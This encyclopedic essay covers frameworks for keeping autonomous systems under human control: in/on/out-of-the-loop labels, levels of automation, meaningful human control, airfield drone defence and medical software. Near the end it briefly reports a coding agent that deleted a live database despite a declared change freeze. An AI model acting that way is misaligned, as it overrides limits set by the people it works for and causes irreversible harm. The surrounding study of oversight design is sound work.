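# Structured collaboration frameworks for keeping autonomous systems within set limits in high-stakes settings

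## What a structured collaboration framework is

A structured collaboration framework is a set of rules and technical controls for how people and an autonomous system work together. It defines what the system may do alone, what people must decide, how people monitor the system and intervene, and who is responsible for the result. The rules include orders, procedures and training requirements. The technical controls are hardware and software, such as a switch that cuts power to a gun or a program that blocks a forbidden command. Armed forces create such frameworks for weapons, hospitals for diagnostic software, and regulators for driverless cars.

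An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without a person directing each one. This broad definition covers a ship's gun that tracks and fires at incoming missiles, a car that picks its own route, and an AI agent, which uses a language model to plan and acts through software tools. Some writers define the term more narrowly. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), reserves "autonomous" for robots that cope with open, unstructured surroundings, and calls a machine "automatic" if it runs through a programmed sequence in a structured setting. By that definition, the Phalanx, a US Navy gun that searches for, evaluates and engages threats by itself, is only automatic. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select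 and engage targets with no further action by an operator, which seems to include the Phalanx. The broader definition suits this subject better because even a simple machine needs limits when nobody directs each step.

The operator is the person who watches or directs the system while it runs. Military use also involves a commander, who authorises the use and is accountable for it.

A guardrail is a limit on what the system may do. It can be a rule, such as an order not to fire toward a village, or a mechanism, such as a metal stop that keeps the barrel from turning that way. The operating envelope is the full set of conditions within which the system may act: place, time, task, target type and environment. Engineers often use "operational design domain" for much the same idea. The envelope is hard to define. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of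 autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. Data from the edge of its envelope could degrade its output until the controllers can no longer make sense of it. The paper suggests a warning at the edge, or a safety margin around it, but acknowledges that a system may have trouble detecting the edge and that nobody yet knows how to validate such boundaries well.

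The same authors call a system high-stakes when errors have severe consequences, when uncertainty or time pressure is high, and when people have little chance to reverse an error. Their example is a December 2023 incident in which a controller with a heavy, complex workload missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. Irreversibility probably shapes a framework more than the other conditions do, since it determines where a person's approval is worth the delay. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) offers some evidence that practitioners already work this way. It examines a public collection of specifications for running coding agents and finds a human approval step in 36 percent of them, mostly where an action destroys something, affects a live system, spends money or reaches the outside world.

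### The five elements

Anyone writing a framework has to settle five things. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each in its description of a hospital that uses software to look for bleeding in head scans.

1. Who does which task. The software analyses the scan, marks suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist or emergency doctor interprets the image and decides on treatment.
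2. What the limits are. A governance committee can restrict the software to certain groups of patients.
3. What people see. The radiologist sees the marked scan and the score, while safety officers see dashboards that summarise trends across many patients.
4. When and how people step in. The radiologist overrides a wrong result on the spot. The clinical lead can suspend the software for a whole class of cases and report the fault to the vendor.
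5. Who authorised the use and who answers for it. The hospital's governance rules cover the deployment, and a senior radiologist and a clinical safety officer share the duty of checking how it goes.

The elements depend on one another. A person can intervene usefully only with enough understanding to recognise trouble and enough control to act on it. A stop button is of little use to someone whose screen doesn't show the fault. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Such an arrangement can look complete on paper because it names a responsible person.

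It can also be unclear which person is responsible for what. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for a hiring system, writing down the roles exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the oversight to the other. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) call the wider problem "authority confusion" in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*. A vague design makes it unclear who has the power to decide, and that uncertainty affects everything the team does afterwards. Both findings favour assigning roles before the system runs, although neither work measures how much harm written roles prevent.

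A recent US draft law includes most of the same elements for military systems. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved text on autonomous weapons as part of its annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text would require supervision by operators, a method of intervening or terminating, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Systems would also have to comply with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, and commanders and operators would keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. The text is least specific about the division of tasks, for which it relies on the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon already uses this phrase, which has lacked a clear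 definition. American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 by saying that the right level changes with the setting. That is a fair reason to keep a general policy open, but a commander still needs to know what level is right for a particular site.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussion of human control uses three labels rather than five elements. Human Rights Watch applied these labels to weapons in 2012, and they now appear almost unchanged in writing about coding agents.

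With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the action. The SGR-1, a sentry robot that South Korea installed for testing along the Demilitarized Zone in 2010, detects people by heat and motion and alerts a command centre, where soldiers decide whether to fire its gun. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. A coding agent may edit and test files for hours while a developer watches a dashboard and intervenes only when something looks wrong. With a human out of the loop, no person can intervene in time. The V2U, an attack drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, can reportedly find, choose and strike a target when jamming has cut off radio control, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

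Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, restate the distinction between a human "in the loop" and one "on the loop" in causal terms. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce a result without them, and on the loop if it would run anyway but they can redirect it. This test separates arrangements that can look identical on a screen. For example, one weapon fires only if the operator presses "yes", while another fires unless the operator presses "no" within a few seconds. If the operator is distracted, only the second weapon fires.

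The labels mark a real difference, but they are too coarse to serve as a specification, partly because they describe a whole machine while a person's role changes from task to task. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for the first task, on it for the second and out of it for the third. Even in the third, the driver may have influenced the braking by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand.

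The labels also leave out how much time and information the operator has. The C-RAM, a land-based version of the Phalanx, shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. A US Army publication describes an operator who certifies each target, which would put a human in the loop. The military analyst P. W. Singer describes an operator who can only veto, has half a second to do it, and is seldom willing to challenge the machine, which would put the human on the loop. Human Rights Watch treats a weapon as effectively out of the loop when supervision is very limited, as it is with a half-second veto. The same gun can thus plausibly carry all three labels. The reluctance Singer describes also suggests automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, which the labels don't cover either.

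A label can also change while the hardware stays the same. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop". But according to Just Security, its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call to engage or abort, which amounts to a human in the loop. The SGR-1 reportedly has an automatic mode in which it can decide to fire on its own. In both cases the label depends on which mode people set and what orders they write, so the specification has to cover both.

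Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the loop metaphor for systems that produce decisions, such as those that sort patients or applicants. A remotely supervised robot has an actual loop, in which information travels from its sensors to a person and instructions travel back to its motors, but decision software usually has no such return path. The phrase also confuses being informed with being in control, since a colleague kept "in the loop" receives news but normally does nothing about it. Vendors can exploit this confusion to make a product sound safe, which is the practice the title refers to. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) points out that in many systems labelled human-in-the-loop, the person is the main decision-maker and the software only advises, so "AI-in-the-loop" would be more accurate. The hospital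 scan software is one example.

The objection from Wilson and colleagues is stronger against hiring software than against guns and vehicles, which have a physical loop. For guns and vehicles, "gate or switch" is still a good first question to ask about each task. Wilson and colleagues would instead have people ask who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any effect. Those questions cover much of the same ground as the five elements, and people can answer hardly any of them from a label.

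### From task lists to AI agents

The field began in 1951, when a group under the American psychologist Paul Fitts, working on air traffic control, listed what people do better and what machines do better as a guide to assigning tasks. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank introduced levels of automation, a scale from full human control to full machine control, so a task no longer had to go entirely to one or the other. Decades of research on aviation, nuclear power and industrial plants followed. The debate over autonomous weapons then brought the subject into public politics. Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons on 19 November 2012, and two days later the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), known as Directive 3000.09, took effect. Stop Killer Robots' *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* describes the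 directive as the first policy announcement by any country on such weapons.

International debate picked up within months. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts how a coalition of civil society groups launched a campaign for a ban in April 2013, and how 117 states agreed that November to hold a meeting of experts. Much of the argument since then has been about "meaningful human control", the demand that people understand and influence a system enough to be responsible for what it does. In 2025 government experts were still discussing draft text, including definitions. By then AI agents had begun to appear that did not fit the older categories, which assume one machine and one operator. Ahmed and colleagues observe that people increasingly supervise networks of agents, and *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that military agents bring control failures that existing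 safety frameworks do not address. It is unclear how the Pentagon's definitions would classify an agent that plans an operation and proposes it to a commander but may never fire a weapon itself. In 2026 a White House memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

### An airfield and its drones

A military post might defend an airfield against small drones, using radar and cameras to find them and jammers and a gun to stop them. Hostile drones can arrive faster than an operator can study each one, while friendly drones and crewed aircraft use the same airspace and people live outside the airfield. Before any attack, the commander has to decide what the system may do by itself, what must wait for the operator, and what the system should do if it loses its link to the operator.

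## Arguments for and against structured collaboration

The airfield commander could skip most of this work by having soldiers aim and fire everything by hand, or by switching the gun to automatic and trusting it. A structured framework lies between these two options and has critics on both sides. Some say the person working with the machine has no real control, while others say that person is unnecessary, at least once the machine is running.

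### Different mistakes

People and machines tend to make different mistakes. Software doesn't tire or panic, but it only compares sensor data with patterns from its training, so it can fail in unfamiliar scenes. A soldier can infer what a stranger intends, but may be exhausted or afraid. If they err at different times, each can catch some of the other's errors, so together they should make fewer grave mistakes than either alone.

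Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a mistake he made while leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised fire, his men engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that software that compared the feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He would still leave the decision to a person in close ground combat, because software calculates probabilities and can't judge intent. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse a sensor.

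A human check is much less useful if the person sees the machine's answer first. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) argues this about software that recommends targets. The recommendation frames everything the analyst considers afterwards, automation bias sets in, and approval becomes a formality. In Wood's view, nobody then has meaningful control, even though a human must still approve every strike.

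Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, draws the harsher conclusion that a rule requiring human oversight can legitimise a flawed tool. If the reviewers can't catch the tool's errors, the rule leaves those errors in place. The rule also gives the agency an easy answer to anyone who asks whether it should use the tool at all.

Both objections are strongest against badly designed approval procedures. A designer can have operators record their own judgement before they see the machine's output, give them a separate camera feed, and allow enough time to use it. An agency can plant known errors before deployment and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch few, the agency should narrow the tool's use or drop it. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, accept that for some tasks the tolerable risk may be so low that AI brings no net benefit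 even under human control. Green's objection still holds where a law requires only a human reviewer, because nobody then has to measure how many errors the reviewer catches. Experiments have given mixed results on whether people and AI together outperform the better of the two, so the argument that they make different mistakes is a reason to test a team rather than to assume that it works.

### Responsibility and the nearest operator

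It is fair to hold people responsible for an act only if they understood what they were doing and could have influenced it. If an autonomous system kills a bystander and nobody met both conditions, neither the machine nor any person can fairly be held responsible for the death. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and closing it is the main moral reason to build a framework around at least one person who understands the system and can influence it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, add a legal reason. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a framework that merely names someone to blame may be hard to enforce in court as well as unfair.

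When a complex system fails, a person who had limited control over it often absorbs the blame, becoming a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes this term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest operator.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought too much water was flowing and shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known about a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. Within two weeks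 of the accident, a front-page headline blamed "human error". A presidential commission later wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures, but it also described systemic causes.

If this pattern is general, adding an operator to an automated system provides someone to blame but adds little control. The natural reply is to match responsibility to control: a framework can name the designer who chose the gauges and the manager who postponed the repair, and record what each could know and change. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it, which was fair because he had the authority to hold fire. The operators at Three Mile Island, by contrast, were acting on false readings caused by other people's decisions.

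Written roles would help an investigator see that difference, but they have less effect on newspapers and prosecutors. Expert reports gave a more complicated account of Three Mile Island, yet in the popular version the operators were still to blame. When Elish wrote, the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 still faced possible manslaughter charges.

### Tracking and tracing

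Meaningful human control is supposed to guarantee the understanding and influence that responsibility requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to say what it consists of, because policymakers and engineers were using the phrase without a detailed theory. A place in the loop is not enough, they argue, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on may have no idea what it does to whom. They borrow the idea of "guidance control" from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, for whom people control an act when it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. From this they derive two necessary conditions:

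- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** It is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person, somewhere in the chain of design and operation, who properly understands the system and the moral significance of using it.

If the airfield's gun keeps firing at a drone that has drifted over houses, it fails tracking because it does not respond to the commander's strong reason to spare the residents. It fails even if an operator watches every shot. The arrangement fails tracing if nobody from the manufacturer to the crew knows which friendly aircraft the gun tends to mistake for drones, even if the gun has behaved perfectly so far. Neither condition requires a live operator, and a designer or commander could satisfy tracing.

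Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition. Wood thinks the condition is too demanding for a machine. He gives the example of an office thermostat whose owner has a moral reason to turn up the heat because a colleague with a medical condition is coming to visit. The thermostat can't respond to that reason, but it is still under the owner's control, and if the colleague falls ill, the owner is at fault. Wood adds that no law requires a weapon to track reasons either. One way to keep the condition is to apply it to the person and the device together. If a commander forbids firing over houses and has engineers build that limit into the gun, the commander and gun together respond to the residents' safety, even though the gun alone does not.

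Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, takes this wider view and tries to make the theory usable by engineers. Tracking and tracing are two of his nine principles. The other seven are:

- Distinguish "proximal" control, by people and machines close to the operation, from "distal" control by designers, regulators and society.
- Treat the technology, its users and the institutions around them as one system of interacting parts, and test the parts.
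- Apply the idea both to designing a new system and to evaluating one already in use.
- Correct the system, and retrain the people, as experience accumulates.
- Involve a broad range of stakeholders in design and evaluation.
- State clearly what the machine and the operator each do when they share control.
- Build in redundancy, which the original theory left out.

To apply the principles, a team lists everyone who can affect the system, works out what each person knows and can do, and looks for gaps in the chain between them. For a hospital's diagnostic software, this means deciding whether the doctor, the hospital or the supplier has final responsibility, and having the software alert a clinician when its confidence is low. Calvert admits that tracking is harder to capture than tracing, because the relevant reasons come from many people and someone has to define and validate them for each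 system. He built the framework from published work, with advice from six experts, and reports no trial of it, so it is a checklist for finding gaps, with no evidence yet that using it prevents accidents.

Calvert and Wood also differ about machines that learn. Calvert counts a system's learning from experience as one way to improve human control. Wood excludes weapons that learn in the field because his case assumes that people keep ultimate control of the program. For an airfield, Wood's position looks safer. A commander who has tested a gun knows little about its software once that software has altered itself. Engineers could still let the software learn between deployments and test each new version before the crew uses it.

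### The law of war and the people who apply it

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians, and it forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military gain. These rules bind people, since weapons are not expected to make legal decisions. Applying them often requires judging a stranger's intentions or how much harm a particular target justifies. A person has to make those judgments, so a framework has to specify who does so and when. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgment across the whole engagement and warns against fixating on what an operator can do after activating the weapon.

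People can be very bad at these judgments in combat. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, accuses critics of comparing machines with an ideal soldier who doesn't exist. He considers a Human Rights Watch scenario in which children play with realistic toy guns near a soldier while their mother looks on in fear. To hold fire, the soldier must read her expression correctly, recognise that the children are playing rather than fighting, and lower his weapon in time. Heller then supposes that the children are fifteen-year-old boys and that the soldier hasn't slept for thirty-six hours and has recently seen a friend die.

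He also cites laboratory experiments in which police officers had to decide quickly whether to shoot men holding either guns or harmless objects. The officers mistakenly shot Black men far more often than white men, although race did not affect how well they told guns from objects. In another experiment, military cadets mistook tools for weapons more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. Heller expects autonomous weapons to eventually obey the law better than soldiers do. He would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", which relies on rigorous approval of the weapon, and of the people who oversee it, before use.

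Marta Bo, replying to Heller, rejects the comparison between humans and weapons, including the claim that the weapons will be far more accurate. Heller's own article gives a reason to doubt that claim. He insists that an autonomous weapon decides nothing and only carries out targeting rules that people have programmed, so human prejudices and oversights can enter through those rules. Proof that frightened soldiers make mistakes also does not show that a machine would do better in the same situation. Certification would have to show that it would, and Calvert notes that engineers have no established methods for testing such systems rigorously.

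Heller's experiments all involve split-second decisions, so they support the narrower conclusion that human judgment seems unreliable when decisions must be made that fast. A commander who decides the day before where the gun may fire is under much less pressure.

### Limits set beforehand

Commanders need to foresee roughly what a weapon will do before they can responsibly use it, and limits on place, time and target narrow what it can do. Such limits therefore let them use an imperfect system sooner, and in more places, than if they had to wait for one that is safe everywhere. Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. The commander can keep it away from farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are at home but tanks are still deployed. Deptula, in *An Operational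 Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, goes further and argues that, with suitable control measures, such weapons can make the use of force more ethical.

But wider use may itself be the harm. *Crimes of Dispassion* warns that systematic violence featured in some of the most destructive episodes in modern history, including genocide, and that the rapid spread of AI-enabled weapons deserves scrutiny in that light. Even Heller is persuaded by the objection that democracies may go to war more easily if machines replace soldiers and fewer soldiers die, though he adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect. A commander can reply that limits also rule out uses that would otherwise be tempting. That is true of a particular weapon in a particular situation, but governments decide whether to fight, and limits on how a weapon operates don't settle that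 question. The commander's argument therefore establishes little beyond a military advantage.

Wood uses the same reasoning to argue against live oversight. In his view, people control a machine if they understand it well enough to foresee what it will do and can set limits that narrow the possible outcomes. They can do both before launch, so a weapon can be under meaningful human control even with a human out of the loop. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and argues that people need to be in only the policy loop.

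Some of the limits Wood has in mind are physical. A drone with one grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't reach a city fifty miles away. Others are settings, such as a timer that shuts the weapon down after an hour, a list of markings it must not strike, or a rule that several sensors must agree before it fires. Wood points out that armies already use mines, long-range artillery and missiles that nobody steers after launch. He calls the demand for direct human control over every attack a ban in disguise, because it would also forbid many missile defences.

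Wood argues that humans can have more control when nobody is in the loop than when somebody is. In his view, a weapon that carries out a plan its commander has thought through extends the commander's will, even with nobody watching, while software that recommends targets to a deferential analyst takes over the analyst's will.

Limits set beforehand cover only what somebody foresaw. If a medical helicopter arrives at the airfield unannounced, an alert operator can stop the gun, but a list of scheduled flights offers no protection. Wood replies that all weapons carry this risk, since a civilian can step into the path of a bullet after the soldier fires, and that longer times and distances call for more precautions. This reply is convincing for a shell, which lands soon after firing, but weaker for a drone that searches for hours, because conditions are more likely to change from what was planned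 for with every extra hour.

Wood's case also depends on narrow limits in place and time, on competent users and on states that act in good faith. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the first condition, as it identifies the urgent problem as the spread of modern AI into a wider range of military settings than earlier, more bounded autonomous systems reached. Preset limits are probably enough on their own for a short engagement in a well-known and nearly empty place. Elsewhere, a live operator still helps if the operator can see the problem and has time to act. Wood's argument also keeps most of a structured framework, since he relies on written limits, trained users and a commander who answers for the result.

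### Supervision or teaming

When a person stays involved, a framework can treat them as the machine's supervisor or its teammate. Tsamados and colleagues compare the two approaches, which give the operator quite different jobs.

| | Supervision | Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Division of tasks | Mostly fixed beforehand | Changes as the work goes on |
| The operator's work | Plan, instruct, watch, step in when needed, learn from the result | Contribute throughout and agree with the system who does what |
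| What the operator needs | A clear sense of normal behaviour and the skill to take over | A shared picture of the task, and knowledge of the system's habits from repeated joint training |

It is difficult for operators to stay attentive for long periods and then act competently at short notice, as supervision requires. Operators who mostly watch lose practice and miss warning signs, so they intervene badly, and their organisation may respond by automating even more. The Patriot, a US air defence missile system with a history of firing on friendly forces, is an example of this danger. An Army investigation found that training standards were missing and that operators commonly lost track of what was in the air.

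Tsamados and colleagues expect the problem to grow with foundation models, the large, general-purpose models behind today's AI agents. These models work faster than a person can follow and can produce different results from the same request, so a supervisor may not know what abnormal behaviour looks like.

Teaming is meant to keep the operator engaged. Besides the shared picture of the task, it requires two-way communication, so that the machine can report a malfunction and the person can report being overloaded. It also requires teammates to commit to an agreed course of action, which makes any departure from it stand out as a possible fault or attack. Finally, it requires conventions that the team develops by working together. Tsamados and colleagues call supervision "negative control" because the person acts only to correct the system, and teaming "positive control" because the person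 helps shape what the system does throughout.

They favour teaming for foundation models, but the evidence for it is limited. They cite a review of 76 experiments on human-machine teams, most of which took place in laboratories, often with simulations or computer games. They also concede that the field lacks clear measures of legal compliance, and that supervision may again become the main approach if more predictable kinds of AI replace today's models.

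Teaming can harm the operator too. *Conscientious Centaurs* describes soldiers who become "enmeshed" with their machines, which may expose them to moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. Changing roles can also make it unclear who decided what, which weakens tracing.

Supervision within tight limits seems the better choice for the airfield's gun, because its task is narrow. An AI agent that helps the commander plan the defence is a better candidate for teaming, because planning involves constant revision and leaves time for discussion. Even with teaming, the authority to open fire should not shift between person and machine during an attack.

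## Dividing tasks between people and machines

To settle who may open fire, the airfield commander first has to break the defence into tasks and decide how much of each one to give the machine. The best-known tool for this is a scale that Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up while studying how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. In the wording that engineers usually cite, it has ten levels:

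1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
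10. It decides and does everything, ignoring the person.

The biggest step is from level 5 to level 6, where the operator moves from being in the loop to being on the loop. From level 7 up, the operator learns of an action only afterwards, if at all, and can stop or undo it only if there is still time. Similar scales now exist for driverless cars.

### A level for each stage

A single level of automation can't describe most real systems. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four stages, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Hospital software that looks for bleeding in head scans would rate high on analysis because it analyses each image without help. It would rate low on deciding and at the bottom on acting, since it plays no part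 in treatment.

To choose the levels, a designer first considers how much mental work each choice would leave the person, whether they would still know what is going on, and whether they would become complacent or lose their skills. The designer then considers the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors. The effects on the person come first because automation changes people's work as well as removing some of it. Once software labels every track on the airfield's radar, the operator stops searching for drones and starts checking labels, which is a different job and needs different training.

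The effect of automation seems to depend on which stage of a task the machine takes over. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people ran a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the automation sometimes failed. It helped them most when it carried out the actions, but only while everything worked. After a failure, people recovered worse if the machine had been carrying out the actions. Automating the choice between options lowered workload and raised awareness but hardly improved performance. When people and the machine drew up the options together, they did worse than either did alone. Sharing a stage can therefore reduce performance, so a designer needs a reason to do it.

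*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk et al., 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, presents a design for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. It sets a separate level of autonomy for each of the four stages the military calls observe, orient, decide and act, using an eight-level scale adapted from NASA. The team built two control screens. On one, the system proposes tasks and the operator picks. On the other, the operator sets goals and the system carries out the option it ranks best. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario of growing urgency, and neither screen was better throughout.

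The team then combined the two into a design in which the software gathers and interprets sensor data by itself, though the operator can call up the unfiltered data. The software ranks possible actions and explains the ranking, and the operator can add other actions. It carries out routine manoeuvres automatically, such as keeping the boats apart, but waits for approval before taking safety-critical or escalatory actions. Two more experts reviewed this version, and they too preferred different levels of automation at different stages. Only four experts were consulted in total, and the design is still a concept.

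It also has a flaw that a military user should fix. In the detailed version, "human-approved" actions go ahead after the operator approves them or after a visible countdown runs out. A crew can lock critical tasks to this mode for a whole mission, but the lock offers little protection if the operator's failure to respond counts as approval. Van Tuijn and colleagues class the arrangement as "in the loop", but it is "on the loop" by Baum and Laux's test because the process can produce a result without the person.

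### What levels leave out

Even four separate levels describe only how much the machine does, not how the person and the machine depend on each other while they work. At level 5, the operator of the airfield's gun approves each shot, but to do so sensibly the operator needs a picture of the target, and the system controls the camera.

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) trace the problem to the habit of allocating tasks. Difficult work seldom divides into separate pieces that a designer could hand out without anyone needing to coordinate. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, gives the example of driving. An engineer who treats it as seeing objects and steering round them leaves out the negotiation between road users. A driver with the right of way will wait for a cyclist who speeds in from the left and avoids eye contact, but may go first if the cyclist looks up and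 slows down.

Johnson and colleagues start from interdependence instead. The work can't go ahead unless "hard" dependencies are met, while "soft" ones offer a chance to do it better, as when one teammate warns another that it has started to rain. Meeting one need can also create another. For example, a guide dog helps a blind person find the way, but the person then has to direct the dog.

The interdependence table gives designers a method for doing this. The designer lists the subtasks and the abilities each one requires, then considers each party in turn as the performer, with the others in support, and uses colours to record what each could contribute.

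| Colour | For the performer | For a supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task | Help could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not fully reliably | Help could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some ability, but not enough | The performer needs this help |
| Red | Has no ability to do it | Can't help |

The designer then chooses which of these relationships to support, and each brings three kinds of requirement. Observability means each party can see what it needs to know about the other's condition and the task. Predictability means each acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it. Directability means each can influence the other, by an order, a suggestion or a warning. Johnson and colleagues illustrate all three with an earlier robot that could steer round obstacles but couldn't always tell whether it could drive through one. To help,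 a person had to see the obstacle, the robot had to ask reliably before going on, and the answer had to change what the robot did. The robot's designer met these requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture and a yes-or-no question.

The method faced a hard test in 2013 at the Virtual Robotics Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Twenty-six teams from eight countries operated a simulated humanoid robot over a link with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to walk over rough ground, connect a hose to a tap, and drive a car. Because of the delay, operators couldn't help the robot balance, so Johnson's team put much of its effort into reliable walking. The robot couldn't recognise the hose, so the operator did that. Either the operator or the robot could position the robot's hand, but neither did so reliably, and the team supported both options.

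The team tried three designs for grasping the hose. The first replayed a recorded sequence of successful movements. It kept failing because the robot couldn't tell whether it had hold of the hose and the operator had no chance to check. The second showed the operator each step in advance, but any error still meant abandoning the sequence. The third let the operator change, repeat or skip steps. The team used fifty such sequences in its five hose runs. Half ran without intervention and eight failed, but the team recovered from all eight failures.

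The team won with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. But the competition did not isolate the effect of the method, since the teams also differed in skill and software, and Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have invented the same tools without it. The team's operator also had up to thirty minutes for each attempt and could pause to check a grasp, while the airfield's operator may have only seconds to act.

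### Changing the division during a mission

A division of tasks that works when little is happening may fail when twenty drones arrive at once. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes adaptable automation, in which a person changes the level of automation, from adaptive automation, in which the machine changes it. The term "flexible autonomy" covers both. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* also describes a shared arrangement in which the person and the computer suggest changes and approve each other's suggestions.

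The operator, the machine or both together can decide when a task changes hands, and each option has drawbacks. An overloaded operator may be too busy to hand anything over, a machine that switches by itself may leave the operator unsure who is doing what, and mutual approval takes time. *Teaming with Technology*, which pools earlier studies, finds that adaptive automation reliably lowers workload and brings moderate gains in performance and safety. Trust was healthier when an event or the operator's own condition triggered the switch, and when the operator could see the change and quickly reverse it. Switches triggered by falling performance could erode trust, narrow the operator's attention and make it harder to keep up skills if they were opaque or badly timed.

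A NATO working group, HFM-247, has studied how to divide tasks between people and machines. A NASA presentation to the group, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, proposes two-way communication in which the automation explains the reasoning behind its recommendations. Operators could then match their trust in the automation to how reliable it is, and concentrate on the functions that need watching. There is still little military evidence on when to switch tasks between operators and automation. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* introduces STAR-SKY, a testbed for experiments on this question, which has produced only pilot data so far.

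Johnson and colleagues think the main difficulty is knowing what to change and when, because changing one function can affect the whole team in ways that are hard to predict. The airfield could avoid the worst surprises by letting the operator take any task back from the machine at any time, but letting only the commander give it more tasks, and only before an attack. The machine could still suggest changes, and it could adjust how it filters the radar picture by itself, provided the operator can see that it has done so.

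### A ceiling for each action

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets limits on autonomy by action, because one system may do both harmless and dangerous things. The scheme covers AI agents that write software, defend it, or attack it to find weaknesses. It has five levels:

- L0: a person does the work.
- L1: the machine advises, and a person decides and acts.
- L2: the machine acts after a person approves each action.
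- L3: the machine acts by itself within limits that a person has set beforehand. A person can veto its actions and later checks a sample of them.
- L4: the machine acts, and people hear about it afterwards or not at all.

Five properties of an action determine the highest level it may have: how much harm an error would do, how easily someone could undo it, whether the decision must come faster than a competent person can review it, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary could influence the inputs. Ghanem gives most weight to reversibility. In 2025 a coding agent deleted a live database despite a declared freeze on changes, and a stored snapshot made recovery possible.

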